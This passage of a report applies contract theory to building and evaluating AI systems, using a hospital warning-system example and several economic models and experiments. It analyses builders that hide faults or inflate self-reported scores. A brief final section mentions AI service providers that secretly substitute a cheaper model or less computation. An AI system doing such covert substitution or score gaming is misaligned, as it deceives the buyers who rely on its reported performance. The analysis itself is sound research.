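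How much of this carries over to AI depends on whether anyone can trace a failure to the system. If the hospital's warning system stops sounding alarms altogether, the nurses will notice within hours and the cause will be clear. If it fails to flag dialysis patients slightly too often, each case looks like an ordinary miss, and any single patient might have deteriorated even with an alarm. The pattern appears only when someone compares hundreds of records, and many of the hospitals in Huang and colleagues' survey had not checked most of their models. The chance of discovering a fault like this may be lower than one in eight.

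Even when a harm is traced to the system, the builder can blame someone else. The contractor can argue that the hospital changed its record-keeping or that the nurses ignored the alarms. The developer of a general-purpose model can blame whoever adapted the model or wrote the instructions. If the harm consists of many small losses to different people, perhaps nobody will find it worthwhile to dispute the builder's account.

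The builder must also be able to pay. Suppose a small contractor can lose at most 4 before it goes bankrupt, or its contract caps damages at 4. The expected cost of a hidden fault is then 2 instead of 10, and the reward it needs is 10.5, again more than the fee for a sound system. Similarly, Schmitz notes that the number of agents in his model would not matter if they had enough wealth to bear losses. A large AI developer has far more to lose than a small contractor, but a widely used model could also do far more harm, and a court can't collect more than the company has.

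Liability therefore gives a builder a stronger reason to look for some faults than for others. The hospital's contractor will probably test thoroughly for crashes, which would surface quickly and lose it the next contract. It will probably spend less time checking whether the system misses dialysis patients, even if those misses do more harm in the end.

### Hoppe and Kusterer's experiment

Researchers who study real contracts can't observe effort any more than principals can, so Hoppe and Kusterer (2011) tested the theory in a laboratory in *Conflicting tasks and moral hazard*. Kusterer's doctoral thesis gives the full account. The subjects, 474 students at the University of Cologne, played merchants and sales representatives. Each merchant had two products to sell, each worth €15, and offered wages that depended on which products sold. The representatives then chose, unseen by the merchant,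 whether to spend €2 promoting each product. Everyone played once, anonymously.

In the experiment, a product had a 40% chance of selling without promotion, and promoting it added 50 percentage points. In the treatments with conflict, promoting one product also lowered the other's chance by 30 points, as if the two were close substitutes. In the treatments without conflict, promoting one product did not affect the other. Hoppe and Kusterer ran each version with one representative for both products and with a separate representative for each.

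They chose the numbers so that, in theory, two representatives were better when there was conflict. By their formula, a merchant who wanted a single representative to promote both products would have to pay €20 when both sold, or €7.20 on average. A merchant with two representatives could get the same work for €4.17 by paying each one only when their own product sold and the other didn't. A merchant with one representative should therefore settle for having one product promoted.

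| | One agent, conflict | Two agents, conflict | One agent, no conflict | Two agents, no conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 60 | 40 | 57 | 40 |
| Both products promoted | 36.7% | 75% | 87.7% | 70% |
| Merchant's average profit | €7.50 | €7.20 | €14.30 | €10.70 |
| Profit predicted by theory | €12.16 | €13.83 | €22.02 | €19.80 |

When there was a conflict, single representatives promoted both products about half as often as pairs did. Of the single representatives, 40% promoted one product and 23.3% promoted neither. The gap between this treatment and each of the others is far too large to be due to chance. Conflict made no such difference to the pairs. Without conflict, single representatives promoted both products more often than pairs did and earned their merchants more.

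With conflict, merchants with two representatives were predicted to earn slightly more than merchants with one. They earned slightly less, though the difference was not statistically significant. They also promised more in total, while single representatives worked more than predicted. Of the 46 offers to single representatives that Kusterer classes as fair, 45 gave a representative who cared only about money no reason to promote either product. Yet 18 of those 45 representatives promoted both products and 21 promoted one. Kusterer suggests that they were returning the merchants' generosity.

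A hospital might likewise get some honest fault-finding from a contractor in return for a generous fee, but it would be rash to count on this. A manager who delays a release gives up other people's money and has to explain why, whereas the students gave up only a few euros to return a favour. Unlike the students, firms meet again, which could make goodwill either stronger or more calculated. Firms also negotiate, whereas these merchants made offers that the representatives couldn't change. *Hidden Action and Outcome Contractibility* (Hoppe and Schmitz, 2018) reports a later experiment, with 754 participants, in which the two sides could negotiate. When the contract could depend on the outcome, most of them agreed on terms that made the hidden effort worthwhile.

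The experiment also gave representatives no chance to hide a bad result, because the computer reported which products had sold. A contractor testing a system it built could hide a fault, since it may be the only one who knows about it.

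## When one party should do both jobs

The hospital's contractor could also do some evaluation before it builds anything, such as checking whether old patient records contain enough information to predict deterioration a day ahead. If they don't, the project is infeasible, and the contractor may be as keen as the hospital to find that out early. In several economic models, it is better to give both jobs to one party in cases like this, although none of the models is about AI systems.

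### A study the builder does for its own sake

Suppose a feasibility study costs 1 and is always right. Building the system costs 4, and the hospital pays 10 for a system that works and nothing for one that doesn't. The project has a 50% chance of being infeasible. A contractor that builds without studying earns 6 half the time and loses 4 the other half, so it makes 1 on average. A contractor that studies first builds only if the project is feasible, and makes 0.5 × 6 − 1 = 2 on average. The study saves 2 on average and costs 1, so the contractor will do it without separate payment. With these figures, it would do the study for any chance of infeasibility between 25% and about 83%.

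An outside analyst on a fixed fee has no such motive. If the hospital can't see how hard the analyst works, the analyst can save 1 by guessing. The hospital could instead pay the analyst x for recommending a project that succeeds, y for recommending that the hospital stop, and nothing for recommending a project that fails. Studying then earns the analyst x/2 + y/2 − 1, while approving without studying earns x/2 and rejecting without studying earns y. The analyst will study only if y is at least 2 and x at least 4, so the hospital pays at least 3 on average for work that costs 1. The contractor will also charge for its own study, but competition should keep that charge to about 1.

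All this depends on someone other than the contractor judging the finished system. Suppose the contractor runs the final test and has probability s of getting the hospital to pay for a system that doesn't work. Its average profit from building an infeasible system is then 10s − 4 instead of −4. The study is worth its cost only if 0.5 × (4 − 10s) is more than 1, so s must be below 0.2. If s is above 0.4, the contractor will go ahead even with a project it knows to be infeasible.

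The contractor also loses its motive to warn the hospital early about a failing project if the hospital reimburses its building costs, because the hospital then bears the loss. A contractor that bills by the hour could earn more by continuing a doomed project than by giving an early warning.

### Why partial integration can do best

*Optimal Task Design* (Khalil, Kim and Shin, 2006) considers a principal who can't observe what an agent learns from planning. An agent that also carries out the plan has a reason to plan well. But the paper finds that partly integrating the two tasks encourages planning most, because the value of information first rises and then falls as integration increases.

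Suppose that implementing a plan costs 6 or 14, with equal probability, and the fee for implementing it is 10. Learning the cost in advance is worth nothing to a planner that never implements, or to one that must always implement and so breaks even on average either way. If the planner can implement the projects that cost 6 and leave the others to somebody else, knowing the cost is worth 0.5 × 4 = 2 to it. It will then plan at its own expense as long as planning costs less than 2.

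Khalil and colleagues conclude that threatening to use a second agent for implementation can make it easier to motivate planning. The principal may also distort the project's size to make the planner's information more valuable, and may invest more than would be best if there were no hidden effort. The hospital could similarly let the contractor that does the feasibility study build the system in some circumstances and keep the right to bring in another firm in others.

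### Execution as a stake in the advice

Balmaceda, Caldentey and Cufré (2025), in *Simple Contracts for Due Diligence and Execution*, reach a similar conclusion with a different model. A project is either good or bad, and an agent gradually learns which by watching noisy signals that nobody else sees. The principal can execute the project at the same cost as the agent or less, so the only reason to let the agent execute it is to improve the agent's incentives.

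One option is a fixed-term contract. The principal sets the length of the investigation, T, and pays ω(eʳᵀ − 1), where ω is the value of the agent's best alternative and r is the rate at which both sides discount the future. This payment exactly covers what the agent loses by waiting. Since it doesn't depend on the findings, the agent has no reason to misreport them. The principal executes any approved project itself. However, the model assumes that an agent who spends the agreed time learns from it, whereas the analyst in the feasibility example could spend that time idle.

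Under a free-term contract, the agent decides when to stop investigating. It recommends executing the project if its estimate of the probability that the project is bad falls to a lower threshold, and abandoning it if the estimate rises to an upper one. If the estimate starts at 0.6 and the thresholds are 0.2 and 0.9, the agent recommends execution with probability (0.9 − 0.6)/(0.9 − 0.2), or 43%. The principal sets the thresholds indirectly, through the agent's pay. The agent must expect to earn more from executing a good project than from abandoning it, and less from executing a bad one.

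The last condition is hard to meet, because the principal can't fine the agent. If the agent only gives advice, the worst that can happen to it after a bad recommendation is that it gets nothing. But an agent that executes the project bears the cost of doing so, and the principal can withhold the payment that would cover this cost if the results are poor. The agent's expected net earnings from a bad project can then be as low as

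L·W₀ − (1 − L)·α·C.

W₀ is what the agent expects to earn from a good project, C is its cost of execution, and α is the probability that the agent executes the project if it goes ahead. L is how likely even the best results are from a bad project, as a fraction of how likely they are from a good one. With W₀ = 2, C = 4 and L = 0.3, an agent that only gives advice (α = 0) expects to earn at least 0.6 from recommending a bad project, while an agent that always executes what it recommends (α = 1) can expect to lose 2.2.

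In Balmaceda and colleagues' model, the best free-term contract therefore never buys advice alone. If executing the project costs the agent more than its best alternative is worth, the best contract bundles the two jobs only partly, with α between 0 and 1, because it wastes money to use the agent when the principal could execute the project more cheaply. They suggest α could also be the share of the project's tasks the agent carries out. A higher execution cost can widen the range of investigations the principal can induce, because it gives the agent more to lose. This assumes the agent can afford to execute the project even though it can't pay a fine, which is more plausible if the cost is mainly staff time.

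Balmaceda and colleagues couldn't prove which of the two types of contract is better, but in their numerical examples the fixed term does better if the agent has a good alternative or learns slowly, and the free term does better if the agent has a poor alternative or learns fast. They also assume that both sides observe the project's final return, so the agent can't hide a bad recommendation by reporting a good result. One of their examples of existing practice is software consulting, where clients often hire the consultant who assessed an old computer system to upgrade it, but this isn't evidence that such consultants give better advice.

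### When early success makes later work easier

*Allocating control in agency problems with limited liability and sequential hidden actions* (Schmitz, 2005) compares hiring one agent with hiring two for a project with two stages, such as developing a tool and then using it to make a product. Success in the first stage makes effort in the second more effective. A court can verify whether each stage succeeded but not how much effort went into it, and the agents have no money to pay fines.

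If the principal wants second-stage effort only after a first-stage success, hiring one agent for both stages costs less than hiring two. The agent works in the first stage without a separate bonus, because if it fails, it loses the chance to earn a rent in the second. If the principal wants second-stage effort even after a failure, one agent costs more than two. Effort is less effective after a failure, so the principal has to offer a larger rent to motivate it, and a single agent could get that larger rent by shirking in the first stage.

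Suppose effort costs 1 in the first stage and 10 in the second. First-stage effort succeeds half the time, and the first stage always fails without it. An agent who shirks in the second stage succeeds 20% of the time. Effort raises this to 70% after a first-stage success and to 40% after a first-stage failure. The second-stage rent is then 4 after a success and 10 after a failure. The table uses Schmitz's formulas.

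| | Chance of final success | Average pay, one agent | Average pay, two agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-stage effort only after a first-stage success | 45% | 7 | 8 |
| Second-stage effort in every case | 55% | 21 | 18 |

The best arrangement with one agent costs 7. The best with two costs 18 but succeeds more often, so it is worth the extra 11 if the final product is worth more than 110. Schmitz therefore finds that principals should use one agent when the stakes are low and two when they are high. The incentive is reversed in his 2012 model, where early success makes later effort less effective.

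Experience can make one agent the better choice. In this example, if a newcomer's second-stage costs were more than about 18% above those of the agent who did the first stage, one agent would be better however high the stakes. Collusion also makes using two agents less attractive, because the second may bribe the first to fail. If half of every bribe were wasted, the product would have to be worth 125 to justify two agents. If the principal can wait for the first result before choosing, it can keep the first agent after a success and replace it after a failure, which is better than committing to two agents from the start.

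The buyer of an AI system could use this last arrangement if it can tell whether the first stage succeeded. A hospital, for example, can check whether a contractor has delivered a usable set of labelled records. It would have more difficulty checking a report that the project is infeasible, and a contractor that would lose the building work by reporting bad news would have a reason to withhold it.

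### Whether the work comes apart

The models so far assume that the principal can divide the work cleanly. When a firm outsources an information-services project, the choice between one vendor and several depends partly on whether the tasks are modular, meaning that separate vendors can do them without much coordination, and on how closely the contract's metric tracks the project's revenue. If the tasks are modular, economic theory favours several vendors unless the metric tracks revenue perfectly. If the tasks are closely intertwined, either choice can be better. A single vendor is better if the metric tracks revenue perfectly or a court could verify the revenue itself, because hidden effort then causes less trouble with one vendor than with several.

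Testing a finished warning system looks fairly easy to separate from building it, since a tester mainly needs the system and some suitable records. Debugging is harder to separate because finding the cause of an error often requires knowing how the builder prepared the data. A score that the contractor calculates itself may also be a poor guide to the system's value to the hospital. Under the theory, the hospital therefore has more reason to use a separate party for the final test than for routine testing during development.

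*Job Design and Incentives* (Balmaceda, 2011) likewise finds that the principal should put all the tasks in one job if the contract can depend directly on output. *Optimal Task Assignment* (Balmaceda, 2014) finds that, with a single aggregate measure of performance, the principal can obtain any combination of efforts from separate agents. Some combinations can't be obtained from one agent with several tasks, but the rest cost the principal less.

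The choice can also depend on how much the parties value future business. Ishihara (2016), in *On Multitasking and Job Design in Relational Contracts*, studies informal agreements that last only as long as both sides find them worth keeping. Splitting the tasks reduces the harm done by a distorted measure but makes the agreement harder to sustain. In his model, a single agent is therefore best unless the parties care enough about the future.

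### What the builder knows

The builder usually knows best where its system is likely to fail. The hospital's contractor knows which records it threw out, which wards supplied too little data, and which patients earlier versions handled poorly. Suppose a fault affects one of 40 groups of patients and the budget covers tests on ten of them. A tester choosing ten groups at random would include the affected group 25% of the time. A builder that knew enough to narrow the likely groups to ten that included the affected one could test it every time, if it was willing to look for the fault.

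The builder can also pass this knowledge to a separate tester. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that outside evaluators need such contextual information as well as access to the system. But a builder may prefer to share only some of what it knows. In *Relying on the Metrics of Evaluated Agents*, Wang, Jordan and colleagues (2024) model an agent that knows of a useful metric the principal has never thought of. The metric is related to how much a job will cost the agent. Before the principal sets the price, the agent decides whether to reveal the metric. If it does, the principal can verify the metric and make the price depend on it.

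They prove that, under certain conditions on costs and on the value of the job, the agent will reveal a metric that identifies its most costly jobs and conceal one that identifies its cheapest. Suppose a job is worth 120,000 dollars to a buyer and costs a contractor anything from 0 to 100,000, with every amount equally likely. Without a metric, the buyer's best offer is 60,000, and the contractor's average profit is 18,000. If the contractor reveals a metric that flags jobs costing more than 80,000, the buyer will offer 100,000 for those and still 60,000 for the rest, and the contractor's average profit rises to 20,000. If the metric flags jobs costing less than 20,000, the buyer will offer 20,000 for those and 70,000 for the rest, and the contractor's average profit falls to 14,500. The buyer gains from either metric, but in this example gains more from the one the contractor would conceal.

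The hospital's contractor would therefore readily suggest measuring how incomplete the hospital's records are, since the result could justify a higher fee. It would be less willing to mention a measure showing that the hospital's patients closely resemble those of the contractor's last client, so the contractor could reuse most of an existing system. The hospital could still ask about this, but the principal in the model can't, because it doesn't know there is anything to ask about.

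Wang and colleagues also let the agent blur the metric, so that it sometimes shows a random value instead of the true one. In some cases an agent that would conceal the exact metric will reveal the blurred one, and both sides gain. A buyer may then do better to accept a rough measure than to insist on a precise one and get nothing. These results concern how hard a job is for the agent, not which measures of a finished system's quality a builder would reveal. But a builder paid by the score has a reason to suggest the measures on which it does well.

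### Criteria for assigning AI evaluations

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) sets out nine criteria for deciding who should design a test of an AI model. The candidates are government bodies such as AI safety institutes, those bodies working with hired experts, grant-funded third parties, and the AI companies themselves. The companies offer a lot of expertise at low cost, but they have a conflict of interest, and the quality of their work is harder for others to check.

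Rare expertise and the need for access to the model can both be reasons for the company that builds a model to design its tests too, particularly if the designers have to adapt their prompts to that model over many rounds. If a test will work on any model, its designers may not need access to the one that evaluators eventually test. When a test is needed urgently, that is a reason to choose whoever can produce it fastest. The designers must also be able to afford the work, which can be expensive.

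Two other criteria favour governments. Tests for dangers such as biological weapons may require classified data, although Thurnherr and colleagues warn against exaggerating this, since many useful tests of biological risk don't need it. The more important it is to prevent a harm, the more the test designers' incentives should favour preventing it, so publicly accountable bodies should play a bigger part if both the companies and the third parties have other incentives. Third parties may well have such incentives, because an evaluator that needs repeat business from AI companies has a reason to please those companies.

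The framework is adapted from *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), which drew on evaluation regimes in nine other settings. According to Thurnherr and colleagues, public bodies in those regimes tended to be more involved where the risks were high and the information was sensitive, but too much public involvement could make a regime less efficient.

A company could design a test that a government institute then runs. This would use the company's knowledge without letting it report its own score. However, the company would still decide what the test leaves out. Thurnherr and colleagues also note that interpreting a result may require detailed knowledge of how the designers developed the test.

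### Before and after building

Whether one party should do both jobs depends more on who loses money if the evaluation is wrong than on when the evaluation is done. Timing still matters. The feasibility example and the models of planning and due diligence fit the rule that bundling helps with evaluation done before building and harms evaluation done afterwards, and the theory of conflicting tasks gives a reason to separate the final test from the building work.

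Some evaluation work done before building is risky to leave to the builder. The parties should agree on a definition of deterioration before the contractor starts, but a contractor that chooses the definition alone can pick one that will give it a high score later. A feasibility study is also unreliable if the contractor is paid whether or not the system works, or has very little to lose if the project fails. In Schmitz's 2005 model, using separate agents from the start can be better if the stakes are high.

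Sometimes the contractor that built a system should test it too. It has good reason to do so if it can repair faults cheaply or expects to pay heavily for hidden ones. If it will also operate the system for several years and its income depends on results that the hospital measures, it will want to know about faults before they reduce that income.

AI developers also alternate between building and testing, so a test of one version can inform work on the next. Suppose a company tests a half-trained model to decide whether to spend another 50 million dollars on training it. If a flattering error misleads the company, it will lose that money, so it has a strong reason to measure accurately. But if it later publishes the result to attract customers, the same error could bring in revenue. Outside readers would need to know whether the company chose the test and the runs to count before or after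 it began considering publication.

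## Contracts when nobody knows what effort can achieve

In the feasibility example, the hospital and its contractor agreed that the project had a 50% chance of being infeasible. For a new kind of AI system, they may have no basis for estimating that chance, which makes it hard for the hospital to interpret a low score or choose an incentive. Economists have found contracts that protect the principal even without such an estimate, but only if someone other than the agent measures the result.

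### A hard problem or too little work

Carroll, in *Robust Incentives for Effort* (2013), gives the example of a client who hires a consultant to solve a problem and sees only whether the consultant succeeds. The consultant might find a solution by luck without trying, or work hard and fail because the problem is difficult. A larger test gives a more precise score, but it doesn't show what score a harder-working agent would have achieved.

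Suppose careful work costs the hospital's contractor 2 and gives the system a probability p of reaching 90% accuracy. Otherwise the system reaches 75%, as it always does without careful work. The hospital initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the contractor works carefully. If p is 0.8, a score of 75% lowers that probability to 17%. If p is 0.2, the same score lowers it only to 44%. A hospital that doesn't know p therefore can't tell how strongly a low score counts against the contractor.

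### Risk and ambiguity

Economists call uncertainty "risk" when the parties can put probabilities on the outcomes, and "ambiguity" when they are too uncertain to agree on any probabilities.

If the hospital pays a bonus b for a system that reaches 90%, the contractor will work carefully if pb is at least 2. When both sides know that p is 0.5, they face only risk. A bonus of 4 is enough, and the hospital pays 2 on average. If the hospital knows only that p is between 0.2 and 0.8, it has to offer 10 to be sure of careful work. If p turns out to be 0.8, the hospital will pay 8 on average, when a bonus of 2.5 would have secured the same work for an average of 2.

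The table shows the hospital's expected gain if the contractor knows p and a 90% system is worth 20 more to the hospital than a 75% system.

| Bonus | p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| 4 | 0 | 8 | 12.8 |
| 10 | 2 | 5 | 8 |

A hospital that judges each bonus by its worst case will choose 10. A hospital that thinks p is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8 will choose 2.5, because that raises its average gain from 5 to 7, even though nobody will then work hard on a hard problem. Planning for the worst case is therefore expensive when the problem turns out to be easy.

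A large bonus also makes a false report more tempting. Suppose the contractor runs the test itself, and falsely reporting 90% costs it 3, perhaps through the risk of exposure. A false report isn't worthwhile for a bonus of 2.5, but if the bonus is above 3, the contractor will report 90% whatever the test shows. Its only reason to work carefully is then to avoid the cost of lying. That is worth the effort only if 3p is at least 2, so p must be at least two-thirds, however large the bonus.

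The contractor may not know p either. If it is as cautious as the hospital, it will want a bonus of 10 whatever p is. Mudekereza (2026), in *Motivating Innovation with Misspecified Contracts*, studies an agent who receives a set of plausible models of how an innovation might pay off but fears they are all wrong. An early success that the models don't explain can increase this fear so much that no contract will persuade the agent to continue.

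An overconfident agent causes the opposite problem. *Contracting with an Agent Under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues, 2026) simulates a principal that knows how the environment works and an agent that has a mistaken model of it. The principal promised larger payments than when both had the right model, but it paid out less and ended up better off because the agent overestimated what it would earn. These results are averages over only 20 small, randomly generated problems. A builder that is too optimistic about a new AI system could similarly sign a contract that pays much less than it expects.

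### A guarantee from a share of the output

Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, asks what a principal can guarantee itself when it knows only some of the things the agent could do. The agent may have other options that the principal can't list or assign probabilities to. Neither side minds risk, and the principal can't fine the agent. The principal judges a contract by the lowest expected profit it could bring, over every set of options that includes the known ones. Economists call a contract chosen this way a robust contract.

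Suppose the principal knows of one action, which costs the agent c and produces output worth y on average, and that it pays the agent a share α of whatever output results. The known action would then earn the agent αy − c after costs. The agent will choose something else only if that earns it at least as much, so its expected pay, before subtracting any costs, must be at least αy − c. For every unit it pays the agent, the principal keeps (1 − α)/α units. Its expected profit is therefore at least

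((1 − α)/α)(αy − c) = y + c − αy − c/α.

The guaranteed profit is greatest when c/α² = y, so the best share is √(c/y), which guarantees (√y − √c)². If y is 100 and c is 25, the principal should pay half the output and is guaranteed an expected profit of at least 25. In Carroll's example, the known action produces 90 and costs 10. A share of one-third, the best under the formula, guarantees 40.

With y = 100, c = 25 and a 50% share, the worst case is a shortcut that costs the agent nothing and produces just over 50. The agent prefers it because it earns slightly more than the 25 it would get from the known action, and the principal is left with about 25 instead of 50. A higher share makes the agent less willing to accept a low output but leaves the principal less of the output. The principal's guaranteed payoff is 19 at a share of 70% and 12 at 30%. This protection is expensive, since the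 principal could pay 25 and keep 75 if the known action always produced exactly 100 and the agent's only alternative were to do nothing.

A bonus for reaching a target usually protects the principal less well, because the agent may know a way to just reach it with little effort. Suppose the known action produces 60 or 140 with equal probability, still averaging 100. No single bonus for reaching a target then guarantees the principal more than about 11, while giving the agent a half share of output still guarantees 25. Carroll proves that some linear contract always gives the best guarantee, whichever actions the principal knows. The principal can rely only on a minimum for the agent's expected earnings, and a linear contract turns this into a minimum for the principal's profit. For any other contract, there is a straight-line payment rule that never pays the agent less and gives the principal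 a guarantee at least as high.

This comparison covers only contracts without a random element. A principal that chooses randomly between two shares can guarantee itself more on average. Carroll's result also requires the principal to know at least one action whose output is worth more than it costs. The hospital might know of one if the contractor had built a similar system for a comparable hospital, but it might not for a new kind of system.

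*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) describes a related result in which a linear contract again gives the best guarantee when the principal knows each action's cost and average output, but not how widely the results vary.

A principal that buys repeatedly can also learn what agents can do. *Robust Contracts with Exploration* (Liu, 2022) models a principal that hires a series of agents and sees what each one did. It is still best to start with a linear contract. In the two-period case with one known method, the principal should offer the first agent more than Carroll's share if the next agent may have additional methods, because a higher share is more likely to reveal good ones. If both agents have the same methods, it should offer less than Carroll's share. Liu assumes that the principal observes both the method and its cost, but a hospital would rarely learn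 either from its contractor.

### When the agent reports the output

In Carroll's model, the principal sees the output directly. Suppose instead that the principal pays the agent half of the output the agent reports, and that false reports cost the agent nothing. If the true output is 0 and the agent reports 100, the principal loses 50 and the agent earns 50, compared with the 25 it would have earned from the known action. The guarantee fails because the principal no longer keeps one unit of real output for every unit it pays.

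The principal can recover some of the guarantee if inflating the report is costly. Suppose the agent can report at most 100 and each unit of inflation costs it 0.4. Inflation is worthwhile for the agent under a 50% share but not under a 40% share, which guarantees the principal 22.5. If inflation costs 0.25 per unit or less, no linear contract guarantees any profit, because a share low enough to prevent inflation is too low to pay for the known action.

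Even this limited guarantee conflicts somewhat with Carroll's approach. A principal that can't list every way of doing the work probably can't list every way of inflating the score either, so it has little reason to believe that inflation will cost the agent at least 0.4 per unit.

Carroll's 2013 article also describes a case in which the agent makes a report. An expert investigates a question and advises the principal, for instance on which product to sell. The truth later becomes public, so the principal can base the expert's pay on both the report and the truth. In the best contract, the expert names the best of all the options and the best from a shorter list the principal has drawn up. The principal follows the first recommendation but pays the expert a fraction of what the option from the shorter list would have earned, plus or minus an amount that depends on the truth. Using a shorter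 list can reduce what the principal has to pay.

The hospital could apply the same principle by asking its contractor to predict the system's accuracy and paying only after the system has been used on the wards for a year. The hospital would have to record the outcomes itself, and the contractor would have to be able to wait that long for payment.

### Learning curves

Saig and colleagues assume that the provider knows the learning curve, which is how accuracy depends on the amount of training data. The buyer can estimate the curve by training on a small pilot dataset and extrapolating. The buyer then offers to pay its whole budget if the classifier gets a set number of the buyer's own validation cases right, and nothing otherwise.

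If the provider chooses between a small dataset and a large one, the budget must be at least

(extra cost of the large dataset) / (distance between the two distributions of scores).

The distance is 0 if the two datasets produce each score with the same probability, and 1 if they never produce the same score. In the hospital example, the distance between careful and careless work is p, so the formula gives a bonus of 2/p, as before. Saig and colleagues prove that this all-or-nothing form is best when the buyer knows the curve, extra data brings diminishing returns, and higher scores are stronger evidence of more data.

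They have no such proof for a buyer that only estimates the curve, so they tested this case on real learning curves, mainly for recognising handwritten digits. A buyer that underestimated the achievable accuracy got a slightly worse classifier, but if it overestimated even a little, accuracy collapsed, because the provider saw that the target was out of reach and used the smallest dataset it could. The hospital example has the same asymmetry. If p is actually 0.5, a hospital that estimates 0.4 will offer a bonus of 5 and pay 0.5 more than necessary on average, while one that estimates 0.6 will offer 3.33 and get no careful work.

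A cautious buyer should therefore set its target a little low. But if the provider also runs the pilot, it has a reason to make the problem look harder than it is, because a pessimistic curve leads to an easier target. In Saig and colleagues' model, the buyer runs both the pilot and the final test.

### An unknown limit on accuracy

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study a firm that doesn't know the best accuracy any classifier could reach on its problem. A payment proportional to the score still works well. An extra training example improves expected accuracy by the same amount whether the limit is 80% or 95%, so it also adds the same amount to the provider's expected fee. The provider therefore collects the same number of examples in both cases, and the firm can predict how hard the provider will work without knowing the limit.

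The limit still affects whether the provider will accept the contract, because the payment for a low score on a hard problem might not cover its costs. The proof therefore requires examples to be cheap and the limit to be above some known minimum. If the error that more data can remove falls with the square root of the number of examples, the firm should pay about 30% of what accuracy is worth to it, which guarantees it about 70% of the profit it could make with perfect information. For the proof to apply, examples must be nearly six times cheaper if the firm knows only that the limit is above 50% than if it knows the limit is above 90%.

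If the firm can put probabilities on a few possible limits and has a large enough test set, it can do better with a menu of accuracy levels and payments. Suppose a provider can reach 80% accuracy at a cost of 1 on an easy problem and 4 on a hard one. It can reach 90% only on the easy problem, at a cost of 3. The firm has to offer at least 4 for 80% to get the hard problem done. But then a provider with an easy problem could deliver 80% and make a profit of 3, so the firm has to pay it 6 for 90%. The extra 3 above the provider's cost stops it from pretending that an easy problem is hard.

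The firm can reduce the profit from pretending an easy problem is hard by asking for less on hard problems. If 75% costs 2.5 on the hard problem and 0.5 on the easy one, that profit falls to 2. This is why the best menu in Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' model asks for less data on hard problems than a fully informed firm would. As before, the firm runs the test, because a provider that ran it could deliver 80% on a hard problem and claim the payment for 90%.

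### Tasks of unknown value

The principal may also be unsure how much each of several tasks contributes to the result. Zuo (2024), in *Learning Under Moral Hazard with Instrumental Regression and Generalized Method of Moments*, studies a linear contract that pays a separate rate for each task. Unlike in Holmstrom and Milgrom's teaching example, the principal gets a noisy measurement of every task. Zuo assumes that these measurements are right on average, and that multiplying all the agent's efforts by c multiplies the agent's cost by c^h.

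The agent works on each task until a little more effort would cost as much as it pays. Under Zuo's assumption about costs, the agent's total pay is then h times its cost. The principal gets the benefit minus h times the cost, so it does best when a little more effort on each task is worth h times what it costs the agent. The best pay rate is therefore the task's value divided by h, and the principal doesn't need to know anything about the agent's costs except h. If doubling every effort quadruples the cost, h is 2, and the principal should pay half of what each task is worth.

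The principal can estimate the tasks' values from the results of earlier contracts. Zuo does this using differences in pay rates between those contracts, which change the agents' effort but are unrelated to the errors in measuring it. Because of those errors, simply comparing benefits with measured effort would be misleading. Unlike Carroll's contract, this statistical approach doesn't protect the principal against a worst case.

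Zuo leaves biased measurements to future work, but the method can handle some score inflation if the principal sees the true benefit. In the invented model with k = 1, the builder added one point of inflation for every point of true performance. A principal that compared past contracts would find that each reported point brought half a point of benefit. It would then pay a quarter of a real point's value for each reported point, the rate that maximises its profit if nobody minds risk. A hospital could use this approach only if it had data from many contracts and measured the benefit independently of the builder.

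### Engineers who decide whether to test

In many software companies, engineers build new features and then test them on some users. The company launches a feature if the measured improvement is large enough. *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models an engineer who builds a feature and decides whether to run such a test. Testing is costly for both the engineer and the company, and the engineer knows more than the company about how valuable the feature might be.

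Under the contract, the company pays the engineer a fixed bonus if it launches the feature, plus a share of the feature's long-run value. If that value is negative, the engineer bears a share of the loss, up to a cap.

The bonus creates a problem because tests are noisy. At a common threshold, 2.5% of features with no effect pass by chance. If a test costs the engineer 1, a bonus above 40 makes it profitable to test features the engineer knows are worthless.

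A share of the long-run value would solve this if the engineer could bear unlimited losses. Suppose a test costs the engineer 1 and the company 3. If the engineer gets a quarter of the long-run value, it will test exactly those features whose expected value covers the total cost of 4, and the company will keep 75% of the profit it could make if it knew what the engineer knows. But if the engineer's share of a loss is capped at 5, it pays only 5 for a feature that turns out to be worth −100, instead of 25. Testing a feature that is probably harmful can then be worthwhile for the engineer.

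Liu and colleagues judge each contract by the fraction of the company's fully informed profit that it guarantees. In their basic model, the feature has either a value that both sides know or an alternative value that only the engineer knows. Both sides know the probability of each case, but the company assigns no probabilities to the possible alternative values.

If the known value isn't high enough to justify a test by itself, the company can always guarantee itself some fraction of the profit with either a bonus or a share alone. If the known value is high enough, the result depends on the cap. With a very low cap, no contract of this kind guarantees any fraction. With a medium cap, only a contract that combines a bonus with a share can guarantee one, and with a high cap, only a contract that uses a share alone can.

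When the company is more uncertain, and knows little more than a minimum probability that the feature isn't harmful, no contract of this kind guarantees it a positive fraction of the profit on every worthwhile test. It can still get a guarantee for tests with a large enough expected surplus, and the best contract then uses both a bonus and a share.

This model is closer to a bundled contract than the others, because the engineer builds the feature and decides whether anyone will test it. But the company's testing platform sets the noise level and the launch threshold. If the engineer ran the test and could secretly repeat it 20 times at no extra cost, a worthless feature would have about a 40% chance of passing at least once. Any bonus above about 2.5 would then make testing it worthwhile.

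### The closest models of AI contracts

No published model seems to cover a contract in which one party both builds an AI system and reports its performance, and nobody can put probabilities on what effort will achieve. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) lists the closest theoretical work on paying for AI services. Those models cover providers that secretly use a cheaper language model or less computation for each answer, and users who can leave when performance disappoints them.

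Some papers allow for a principal with limited knowledge. *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation* (2024) derives contracts that work even when the buyer doesn't know what it costs the provider to run its models, with pay that depends on an automated evaluation of the text. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026), the principal learns what share to pay by trying different ones. In one experiment, the agent chose between a smaller and a larger version of Meta's Llama 3.2 model to solve mathematics problems. After 3,000 rounds of testing 21 possible shares, the principal settled on one close to the theoretical best. This kind of learning suits cheap, repeated tasks, but a hospital can't buy thousands of warning systems to find the right incentive.

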